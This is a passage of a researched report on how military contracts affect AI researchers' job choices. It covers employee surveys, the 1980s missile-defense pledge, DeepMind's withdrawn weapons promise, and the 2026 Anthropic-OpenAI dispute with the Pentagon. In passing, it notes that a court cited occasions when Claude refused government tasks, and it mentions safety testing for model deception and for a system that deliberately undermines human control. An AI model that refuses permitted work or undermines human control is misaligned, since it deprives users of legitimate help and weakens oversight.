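| Share of everyone asked about the application | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose researchers working on it | 74% | 41% | 14% |
| Would avoid the project | 55% | 29% | 10% |
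| Would sign a petition | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Would join a public protest | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| Would resign or threaten to resign | 31% | 11% | 2% |

The 31% includes people who would only threaten to resign. Respondents were also imagining a weapon that kills without human approval, which goes much further than most labs' defense work. Surveillance is a closer match to Maven, whose software analyzed drone video, and 11% said they would resign or threaten to resign over surveillance.

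Google's experience suggests that far fewer people resign than say they might, perhaps because resigning can be expensive. In the survey, a little over two people said they would petition against surveillance for every one who said they would resign or threaten to. The letter against Maven drew roughly 330 signatures for each reported resignation. Unreported threats must explain part of the gap, and Google's retreat may have kept some people from leaving. Yet even if 100 more employees had privately threatened to resign, there would still have been about 35 signatures for each person who resigned or threatened to.

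The surveys are probably a better guide to what people do short of resigning than to whether they resign. In both CSET's battlefield scenarios and Zhang and colleagues' survey, the most common response was to avoid the project. In 2020, an engineer at a large company could often do that by joining another team. Changing teams helps less at a frontier lab, because the company sells the military a version of the same general model that most of its researchers help to build. A safety researcher who tests that model for deception before release has also helped prepare it for the Pentagon. Someone who would have avoided a project in 2020 may now have to choose between accepting the work and leaving.

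### Signs that contracts affect where people work

CSET also asked about past behavior, which is usually better evidence than a prediction. Some of the 72 people who answered said that concerns about working with the Pentagon had affected their decisions, most often about where to work and which projects to take, and less often about whether to work with particular colleagues or try to persuade others. This somewhat supports the claim about departures.

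CSET checked federal contracting records and found that 63% of respondents worked at companies that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. Their views on defense work didn't differ detectably from other respondents' views, although they should have been more favorable if military contracts strongly sorted people between employers. Respondents who reported that they had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts were more positive, especially if they had worked on a Pentagon project themselves, but they may have been more positive before they started.

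Ignorance may explain the weak sorting, since people can't avoid an employer over a contract they don't know about. Only 17% of the people Aiken and colleagues surveyed always knew who was funding their projects, and two-thirds were unfamiliar with the AI ethics principles the Pentagon had adopted a few months earlier. Publicity around the 2026 contracts has made applicants to frontier labs more likely to know about them, so sorting could now be stronger than in 2020. The survey could also have missed a moderate effect because CSET's sample was small.

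When CSET asked respondents for the best reason to take military work, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40% mentioned research and funding. When it asked for the best reason to refuse, 59% mentioned doing harm. From a list of possible benefits, nearly half chose the chance to influence the Pentagon. Respondents who felt positive about defense work were more likely to choose that benefit than those who felt negative, so the case for joining to improve things from within seems to appeal most to people already inclined to join.

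People who felt positive about defense work and people who felt negative about it would also respond to different changes. In the positive group, 40% said that a growing threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do the work, compared with 9% of the negative group. Administrative or non-combat work would make 45% of the negative group more willing, compared with 25% of the positive group. Just over 40% of all respondents said that a stronger Pentagon commitment to safety and security, or to privacy and avoiding bias, would make them more willing. But when CSET asked about the Pentagon's actual principles, more than half said that these made no difference, and almost all the rest said that they were now more willing.

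These differences suggest that a lab that wants defense contracts could keep more objectors by limiting combat uses than by giving speeches about competition with China, provided the objectors believed the limits would hold. The speeches would mostly please staff who already agreed.

In RAND's survey, almost 20% of the software engineers at defense contractors had served in the US armed forces, compared with less than 2% of those from Silicon Valley, according to ExecutiveGov. A lab that wants staff with military experience would have to look well beyond the engineers it usually hires. The surveys can't show whether such recruits would make the lab more careful, because none included questions about how engineers would respond to a hazard in an AI system or to a manager who wanted to ignore one.

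### No poll of safety researchers

Zhang and colleagues came closest to identifying safety researchers. They asked people how familiar they were with research on AI safety, which they described as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Of 284 people, 42 (15%) chose the highest level of familiarity, for which the questionnaire's example was having worked on the topic. The published tables break down opinions on military AI by workplace and by where people took their first degree, but not by familiarity with safety.

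Such a breakdown would have been unreliable anyway. Each respondent saw two of the three military applications, so only about 28 of those 42 people would have given an opinion on autonomous weapons. The definition was also broad enough to include someone who made image classifiers harder to fool and had never thought about loss of control.

In the survey, respondents who were more familiar with AI safety were more likely to support pre-publication review, in which researchers discuss the ethical implications of risky work before they publish it. This indirectly suggests that they are generally willing to hold back technology that might do harm, which could extend to military uses. But a researcher who wants to withhold dangerous models from the public might still be happy for a democratic government to have them.

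No published poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked staff at frontier labs, let alone their safety researchers, whether they would accept military work or leave over it. All three surveys ended before ChatGPT's release in 2022 and before frontier labs signed their current defense contracts. Attitudes could have moved either way since then. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and competition with China may have made engineers more sympathetic to defense work, while more capable models may have made them more worried about its consequences.

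The recent evidence either covers other groups or comes from people who chose to take part. In 2026 nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist pressure to loosen limits on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Opposition was widespread enough to organize, but the share of staff who agreed is unclear, because colleagues who supported the Pentagon had nothing to sign and others may have agreed but feared the consequences of saying so.

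In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). AI staff who object to unsupervised weapons therefore share the view of most Americans. Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* summarizes another 2026 survey, which asked officials and others in national security how they weigh risks such as losing control of advanced AI. The respondents resemble people labs might recruit from government, but they don't work at labs.

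Labs could fill this gap by polling staff anonymously before and after signing a defense contract. If they already do, they haven't published the results.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative pledge

A pledge that American physicists made in the 1980s was a more serious commitment than an answer to an anonymous survey. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles, some of them based in space. Many physicists thought the system could not work and that trying to build it would speed up the arms race. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept money from the program.

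By mid-1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed the pledge, including more than half the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments. The signatures were public, so anyone who broke the pledge risked embarrassment in front of colleagues. No follow-up study seems to have checked whether signers kept it, but there was no obvious wave of defections.

The program still found researchers. Its office for university research said it had received thousands of proposals, far more than it could fund. Most of the program's money went to defense companies and government laboratories, which the pledge hardly affected. The program's budget more than doubled between 1985 and 1987, although Congress gave Reagan less than he requested every year. The physicists' opposition may have helped hold the budget down, but so did concern about the deficit and congressional doubts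 about the technology.

The signatories' stated refusal may therefore have predicted their own conduct quite well but almost nothing about whether the program could recruit. A survey that found 30% of AI researchers unwilling to work on weapons would have the same weakness, because a lab needs only enough capable people to fill its posts.

Keeping the pledge was also easy for many signatories. A professor could turn down missile-defense money without giving up a job, and the pledge allowed signatories to accept other Pentagon grants. Those who had never planned to apply gave up nothing. A safety researcher at a frontier lab usually can't refuse one customer's money and keep working as before, so the same conviction would probably lead to fewer refusals.

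Safety researchers may be harder to replace than the missile program's staff. That program could recruit physicists and engineers from across the United States, as well as contractors who had built weapons for decades. Far fewer people have tested advanced AI models for deception or loss of control. A lab that lost a few of them could take a long time to rebuild the team, even if it received thousands of applications.

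The pledge probably also kept out of the program many of the scientists who most doubted it would work. They could still criticize missile defense from their universities, and many did, because the main technical arguments rested on published physics. But a safety researcher who leaves a lab loses access to its unreleased models and internal test results, and so has much less evidence to use when criticizing its decisions.

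## DeepMind's promise on weapons and its removal, 2014 to 2025

The physicists who refused missile-defense money in the 1980s could keep their pledge by themselves, but researchers at DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, depended on promises from their employer. Google had reportedly agreed never to use the lab's technology for military purposes, but within about ten years it was selling that technology to armed forces. In February 2025 it deleted the weapons pledge it had published after Project Maven.

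### The condition of the sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. As Google was buying the company, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology.

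TIME reported in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had also obtained a promise that Google would never use their AI for military or surveillance purposes. The terms are not public, and accounts of them differ. In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), the journalist Hal Hodson described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. As he described it, the agreement did not determine which customers could buy DeepMind's current systems. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, wrote that the promise covered military and weapons purposes, but he did not mention surveillance. When he told Hassabis that Google had signed a contract ruling out military use, Hassabis did not dispute it.

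The ethics board did little to enforce any of this. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on it and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer it received came in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well," but that its discussions were confidential. According to TIME, the board met only once before Google's company-wide AI principles replaced it.

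DeepMind also lost much of its independence. Its leaders tried and failed to secure more autonomy in 2021, and in 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other AI team. Google then included DeepMind's technology in the cloud software it sold to governments and militaries, including Israel's defense ministry. One DeepMind employee told TIME that although the lab might once have been unhappy to do military work, "this isn't really our decision any more."

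### Did the promise attract researchers?

No DeepMind researcher appears to have said publicly that the weapons promise persuaded them to join. Current and former employees told Hodson that Hassabis's research program was one of DeepMind's greatest strengths. Hodson wrote that it had attracted hundreds of leading experts by offering important work without the pressures of academia. Many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google.

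The closest to direct testimony is a statement by Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, who told staff in 2024 that she had joined and stayed because of Google's record on safe and responsible AI. But she is an executive, and she was answering critics of the company's military sales and describing its general reputation.

The promise may have helped recruitment more by removing a reason to decline an offer than by attracting candidates. Someone who loved the research but would not work on weapons could accept a job at DeepMind in 2015 without much hesitation. If asked later why they had joined, that person would probably talk about the research and not mention weapons.

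DeepMind made a more public commitment in July 2018, a few weeks after Google published its AI principles. The Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, announced a pledge by more than 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals to "neither participate in nor support" lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind and all three of its founders signed it, according to The Next Web (2018). Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who later went to lead AI safety work at Google DeepMind, also signed. Her signature shows that at least one prominent safety researcher objected to these weapons before joining the lab, but it doesn't show that DeepMind's signature influenced her decision to join.

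Staff could therefore have had any of three promises in mind.

| | Who made it | What it ruled out | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the 2014 sale | Google, privately, to DeepMind's leaders | Military use of DeepMind's AI and, in TIME's account, surveillance | Google later sold DeepMind's AI to militaries |
| AI principles, June 2018 | Google, publicly | AI for weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms, among other uses | Google deleted these exclusions in February 2025 |
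| Autonomous weapons pledge, July 2018 | DeepMind, its founders and many others | Taking part in or supporting lethal autonomous weapons | Google did not mention it when it changed its principles |

Staff could not read the text of the promise with the broadest ban on military work. The autonomous weapons pledge was public, but a signatory could keep it and still sell a military almost anything else.

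### The letter of May 2024

In April 2024, TIME revealed that Google had a direct contract to supply cloud computing and AI services to Israel's defense ministry. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter dated May 16 to the lab's leaders. They said the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict," although they linked to TIME's report and to allegations that Israel used AI to select bombing targets in Gaza. They argued that any involvement with militaries and weapons manufacturers conflicted with Google's AI principles and damaged DeepMind's position as a leader in responsible AI.

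The signatories asked DeepMind's leaders to:

- investigate claims that militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google's cloud services;
- cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology; and
- set up a new body to keep military customers from using it in future.

A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company complied with its AI principles, and that the Israeli contract, known as Project Nimbus, covered government ministries' work on Google's commercial cloud and was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services." At a staff meeting in June, Ibrahim said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that the company's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers.

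Ibrahim's assurance covered what DeepMind built, but the signatories were worried about what Google's customers did with it. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of how governments used its cloud, so it might be unable to check whether a customer was breaking the terms. However, the 2018 principles expressly allowed Google to work with militaries, so the signatories were asking for more than the published rules required.

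By August Google had met none of their demands, according to four people who spoke to TIME. "We have received no meaningful response from leadership," one said. Google had satisfied the Maven protesters in 2018 by letting one small contract lapse, but meeting the 2024 demands would have required withholding part of a general cloud product from a whole class of customers.

### What changed on February 4, 2025

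Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced new AI principles in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. Google removed the section listing applications it would not pursue and replaced its seven objectives with three broad ones: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

| | Google's principles of 2018 | Google's principles of 2025 |
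|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align with those principles, user goals and social responsibility |
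| Benefits and risks | Go ahead where likely benefits "substantially exceed" foreseeable risks | Go ahead where likely benefits "substantially outweigh" foreseeable risks |

Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. Governments and international bodies had published standards that companies could now rely on. Countries were also competing for leadership in AI in "an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape." They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security." They did not mention weapons or explain why working with democracies required Google to drop the exclusion instead of narrowing it.

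Two days later the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), argued that Google had replaced a clear commitment with an "almost meaningless reference to human rights." Its examples of the surveillance at stake included China's use of facial recognition to monitor Uyghurs and Russia's use of it to arrest protesters. On weapons, it noted that the laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid undue collateral damage, and doubted that current AI models were reliable enough for this. The center accepted that Google needed to stay competitive, but wanted it to justify the change and set out the safeguards that would replace the old rules.

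Hassabis defended the change in his interview with Perrigo in April 2025. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, arguing that the fundamental test had always been whether benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm, and that Google still had to respect international law and human rights. He also said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. He added that working with governments would help Google serve regulated industries such as banking and health care.

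He also argued that AI had become widely available. Once a company openly releases a capable model, anyone can use it for anything, so Google achieves less by withholding a similar one. He said DeepMind planned to focus its custom work on areas where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defense and biosecurity, and he thought it had a moral duty to help there.

Hassabis is right that the test of benefits against risks dates from 2018. So does the distinction between general tools and custom work, which Google listed among the factors it would consider. But the 2018 weapons exclusion applied even if Google concluded that a weapon would do far more good than harm. Since February 2025, Google's principles have allowed it to build such a weapon. The company has also been less categorical than Hassabis. Google (2026) wrote that it had "updated" the principles to reflect its latest understanding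 of AI's opportunities and risks.

His plan to focus custom work on cyber defense and biosecurity would reassure many objectors if Google had written it into the principles. But he only mentioned it in an interview, which gives staff little to rely on.

The deletion also made it harder for employees to object. In 2024 the signatories could quote a published exclusion and ask whether a contract breached it. Under the new principles they would have to show that a contract's benefits did not justify its risks, often without knowing how the customer was using the software.

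Safety researchers who worried mainly about loss of control had some reason to welcome the same announcement. Although it loosened Google's rules on customers, it also included a stricter version of the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedures for dealing with dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. The new version recommended stronger security against model theft and, for the first time, addressed the danger that a system might deliberately undermine human control.

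### The union drive of spring 2025

In the weeks before April 26, 2025, about 300 DeepMind employees in London had been trying to join the Communication Workers Union, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Reuters' *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025). They wanted to challenge Google's sale of AI to defense groups with ties to the Israeli government.

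That is 50% more people than signed the 2024 letter, even though the letter was open to the whole lab. Opposition had probably grown, but joining a union is a different commitment from signing a letter, and nobody has reported how many people did both.

Accounts of the Financial Times report give different weight to the deleted pledge. Tech Edition's *DeepMind team in London seeks to unionise over AI concerns* (2025) emphasized employees' anger that Google had removed its promise on weapons and surveillance. Radiance Weekly's *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionise* (2025) focused on the war in Gaza, and quoted an engineer who said staff were "putting two and two together" and believed their work was playing a part in the conflict. Both motives are plausible. Staff had already objected to military customers in the 2024 letter, nine months before the deletion, so the deletion cannot have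 started the dispute, but it may have convinced some people that asking politely would not work.

Joining a union is a more durable form of voice than signing a petition, because members pay dues and have an organization to speak for them. However, British law lets a recognized union insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, but not over whom the employer sells to. In 2026 the union's members at DeepMind held a vote as part of a campaign to end military use of Google's AI, according to Fortune (2026).

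It is unclear how many people resigned over the 2025 change. Anyone who left that spring might have done so because of Gaza, the deleted pledge, a better offer, or all three. The reports also don't include how many of the people joining the union worked on safety.

### Staff who joined under the old terms

A promise about weapons resembles part of a job offer, but it is easier to withdraw than a salary. The model Schneider and colleagues used, in which pay has to make up for moral discomfort, describes people choosing a job. People already in the job must also consider what they would lose by leaving, such as unvested shares, unfinished research and colleagues they like.

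In an invented example, a researcher values a job at 100 before any moral discomfort and the best alternative at 80. While the employer rules out weapons, discomfort lowers the job's value to 90, and the researcher accepts. After the employer drops the promise, discomfort lowers it to 70, so a new candidate with the same views would turn the job down. The current employee would still stay if the losses from leaving lowered the alternative's value by 15, to 65.

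In this example, the lab loses the candidate immediately but keeps an employee who would not take the job today. The employee leaves too once enough of the shares have vested to bring the cost of leaving below 10, perhaps two years after the change, so a count of resignations in the first few months would understate the effect. Dropping the promise may also attract people who want to equip democracies' armed forces, and Hassabis's talk of a moral duty might help recruit them.

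Breaking one promise can also make people doubt the others. Safety researchers depend heavily on commitments that their employer could revise, such as the Frontier Safety Framework. If Google could delete rules it had called "concrete standards," it could also relax its safety procedures when they became expensive. Google did announce the change openly, and it had warned in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned. Companies also need to be able to correct bad rules. But a researcher deciding whether to stay has to guess which rules the company would keep under commercial pressure, and it had kept the weapons exclusion for less than seven years.

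An earlier dispute at DeepMind gives some idea of how staff respond when a promise is threatened. In 2016 Suleyman wrote that DeepMind would never link patients' data from its health projects with Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing DeepMind's health division. Hodson reported that employees there were angry and that more of them planned to leave once the move was complete. DeepMind replied that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent. The evidence is thin because it comes from unnamed people describing plans. The staff may also have disliked their new managers as much as the threat to the promise.

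Hodson also thought that employees' loyalty gave Hassabis considerable power over Google, which would rather have DeepMind's researchers work for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. If so, Hassabis had reason not to disappoint them, because his bargaining power depended partly on their willingness to follow him. Hodson wrote this in 2019, when DeepMind still ran largely as a separate company. Since the 2023 merger, more of its work has gone directly into Google's products, which makes its researchers more valuable to Google but gives Hassabis less room to offer them his own terms.

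## OpenAI and Anthropic's opposite answers to the Pentagon, 2026

The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" terms, which let the government use a model for any legal purpose and prevent the company from setting binding limits of its own. Anthropic refused on February 26, 2026, and lost its government contracts. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the next day.

The two companies compete for the same small group of researchers, so a safety researcher who disliked one company's answer could try to work for the other. This makes the episode a useful test of whether military terms affect where safety staff choose to work. The test is messy, though, because Anthropic had already done a great deal of military work and OpenAI said that its agreement kept the limits Anthropic was defending.

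### Earlier defense work at both companies

Anthropic was one of the Pentagon's closest AI suppliers before it refused any request. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to run its models on the government's classified networks. He wrote that it was also the first to supply the National Laboratories, federal research centers some of which design American nuclear weapons, and the first to build custom models for national security customers. The military used Claude, Anthropic's model, for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

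Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

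Anthropic had also loosened its usual rules for these customers. It kept two contractual bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion.

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned all "military and warfare" uses. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker, on defenses against drones, and in June 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI held back from classified work for longer than Anthropic did because, according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it did not think its safeguards were ready.

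In January 2026, a researcher who wanted nothing to do with the military had little reason to prefer one company over the other. Anthropic did more classified work, but it had written limits on that work into its contracts.

### The demand and the refusal

That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the language. According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk," and use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to serve national defense. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other Claude as essential.

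Amodei refused, and gave a different reason for each of the two limits he wanted to keep. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but objected to mass surveillance inside the United States, which he thought the law had failed to keep up with. Government agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. No analyst has time to combine millions of these records, but a capable model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude lawfully would therefore not have ruled this out.

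He argued that current models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, but it had not accepted. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical, and he called the partly autonomous ones in use in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy."

AI safety researchers spend much of their time on the problem that a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. A researcher could therefore support Anthropic's weapons limit without holding any opinion about war. A pacifist would find the limit less reassuring, since Amodei's argument for it would no longer apply once the models became good enough.

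On February 27 President Trump announced that the government would drop Anthropic from all federal systems, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Both announcements and the news of OpenAI's deal came within a few hours of each other. Hegseth made his formal determination on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

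The label lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. Amodei wrote that the government had never before applied it to an American company. In a second statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the label affected customers only when they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, so most of Anthropic's business could continue.

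Anthropic did not immediately stop supplying the military. With the country in what he called "major combat operations," Amodei promised to provide Claude at nominal cost, with engineers to support it, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed. The military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Researchers who joined Anthropic that spring to avoid war work would therefore have been mistaken about the company.

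### What OpenAI agreed to

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the agreement as keeping the same principles. According to a Verge report reposted by the site TechYes, he wrote that the Pentagon agreed with prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and with human responsibility for the use of force, and that "we put them into our agreement." OpenAI added a third red line, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

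OpenAI's published clauses let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes," and, unlike Anthropic's bans, most of the exceptions restate existing rules. For instance, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." This clause has no effect where no rule requires human control. The Pentagon directive that the contract cites calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and careful testing, but does not ban autonomous weapons.

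OpenAI relied more on how it would run the models. It would keep them on cloud servers, which it says rules out their use in fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on board. It would also keep control of its "safety stack," the training and filtering software that blocks forbidden requests, and have staff with security clearances oversee the work. OpenAI believed these measures protected its red lines better than contract terms alone, and better than Anthropic's original contract had.

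This argument has some merit, because a company that can see how a customer uses its model may catch a violation, whereas a ban on paper depends on the customer's honesty. But filters detect some abuses more easily than others. A request to identify everyone who attended a protest would stand out more than one to merge two purchased databases, which might look like routine office work. And even if the model runs on a server rather than on a drone, an officer can still act on the targets it suggests.

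Surveillance drew the most criticism. According to Notebookcheck, Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon to "make some additions" after concerns that the deal could enable mass surveillance. On March 2, three days after the agreement, OpenAI published new language that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

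| | Limits Anthropic insisted on | OpenAI's agreement after March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Military uses other than the two below | "All lawful purposes" |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law allows it | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human; cloud servers only |
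| Pentagon's response | Excluded Anthropic from its supply chain | Signed |

The amendment directly addressed Amodei's example of purchased records and seems to have given OpenAI one limit stricter than the law, since agencies may legally buy such data. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental, and the new clause opens with "consistent with applicable laws," a phrase lawyers could argue over. Still, by March 2 the two companies were closer on surveillance than their quarrel suggested, though they remained far apart on weapons.

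Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater," and Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). Amodei later apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post. OpenAI told the government that it should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk and asked it to offer every lab the same terms.

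### The dispute in December 2026

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. The company won one case and lost the other.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on August 27 that one designation violated the First Amendment, and she issued a permanent injunction blocking it. That designation relied on a law about the risk of sabotage by an "adversary." Lin found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic.

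The second law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's use of it on September 25 by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent and found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy on AI safety.

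Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018. No decision had emerged by early December, so the exclusion remained in effect.

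On November 20, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the military was not using Claude for "war activities." He complained that Anthropic would not allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two Amodei had named, and Amodei had said he was proud of work on operational planning. The two sides still give different public accounts of what the dispute was about.

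The appeals court's reasoning is awkward for AI safety researchers because much of their work consists of teaching models to refuse harmful requests. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem. It also relied on Anthropic having trained the model and being able, in theory, to update it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions interfere with government operations.

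If the ruling stands, a lab with defense contracts has a reason to make its government models refuse less, and its managers could come to see its safety researchers' work as a commercial risk. OpenAI has some protection because the Pentagon accepted its safety stack in the contract. That protection would weaken if the two sides later disagreed about what the software blocked.

### The letters and the court brief

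Employees of Google and OpenAI began signing a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," before OpenAI had announced its deal. They asked both companies' leaders to "put aside their differences" and continue refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and "autonomously killing people without human oversight," according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Signatories could remain anonymous to the public, and about half did early on. The signatories were verified current employees, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026).

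Press counts differ because the list grew quickly. On February 27, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 names, which fits the breakdown in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines*.

| Count reported by | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | 175 | Nearly 50 | About 225 |
| Engadget | Almost 400 | The rest | Over 450 |
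| Mr Branding, February 28 | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| Nolan, March 10 | No breakdown | No breakdown | Nearly 900 |
| TechRadar | No breakdown | No breakdown | Almost 1,000 |

Google employees accounted for 86% of the signatures on February 28, but Google's parent employs about 190,000 people and OpenAI had several thousand. A much larger share of OpenAI's staff therefore signed, perhaps 2% compared with 0.3%. Comparing OpenAI with Google DeepMind alone would be fairer, but the published counts don't list DeepMind separately.

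OpenAI's signatories had asked their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon, but by the evening of February 27 those leaders had signed a contract with it. OpenAI could reply that it had obtained the two limits in the letter. Whether a signatory felt betrayed or satisfied would have depended on how they read the contract clauses, and the later signature totals don't show which reaction was more common.

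More than 100 Google employees who worked on AI wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Gemini, Google's model. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position, so he was likely to listen, and writing to him was a low-risk way to object without leaving.

The court brief required more of its signatories than the letter did. On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI asked the court to side with the company, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. They did so in an amicus brief, which outsiders file to give a court their views on a case. The signatories included Dean and staff of Google DeepMind, and they signed as individuals. Nearly 900 people had signed the letter by then.

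The 37 AI staff who signed the brief argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness." An engineer who wanted to build weapons could have made the same argument, so the brief is better evidence that AI staff resented the government's treatment of Anthropic than that they objected to defense work.

Neither document identifies signatories who worked on safety. The brief described them as "engineers, researchers, scientists, and other professionals." Support from Dean, who built much of Google's computing infrastructure and its early machine-learning tools, shows that concern about these limits extended beyond safety teams.

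### Who left OpenAI

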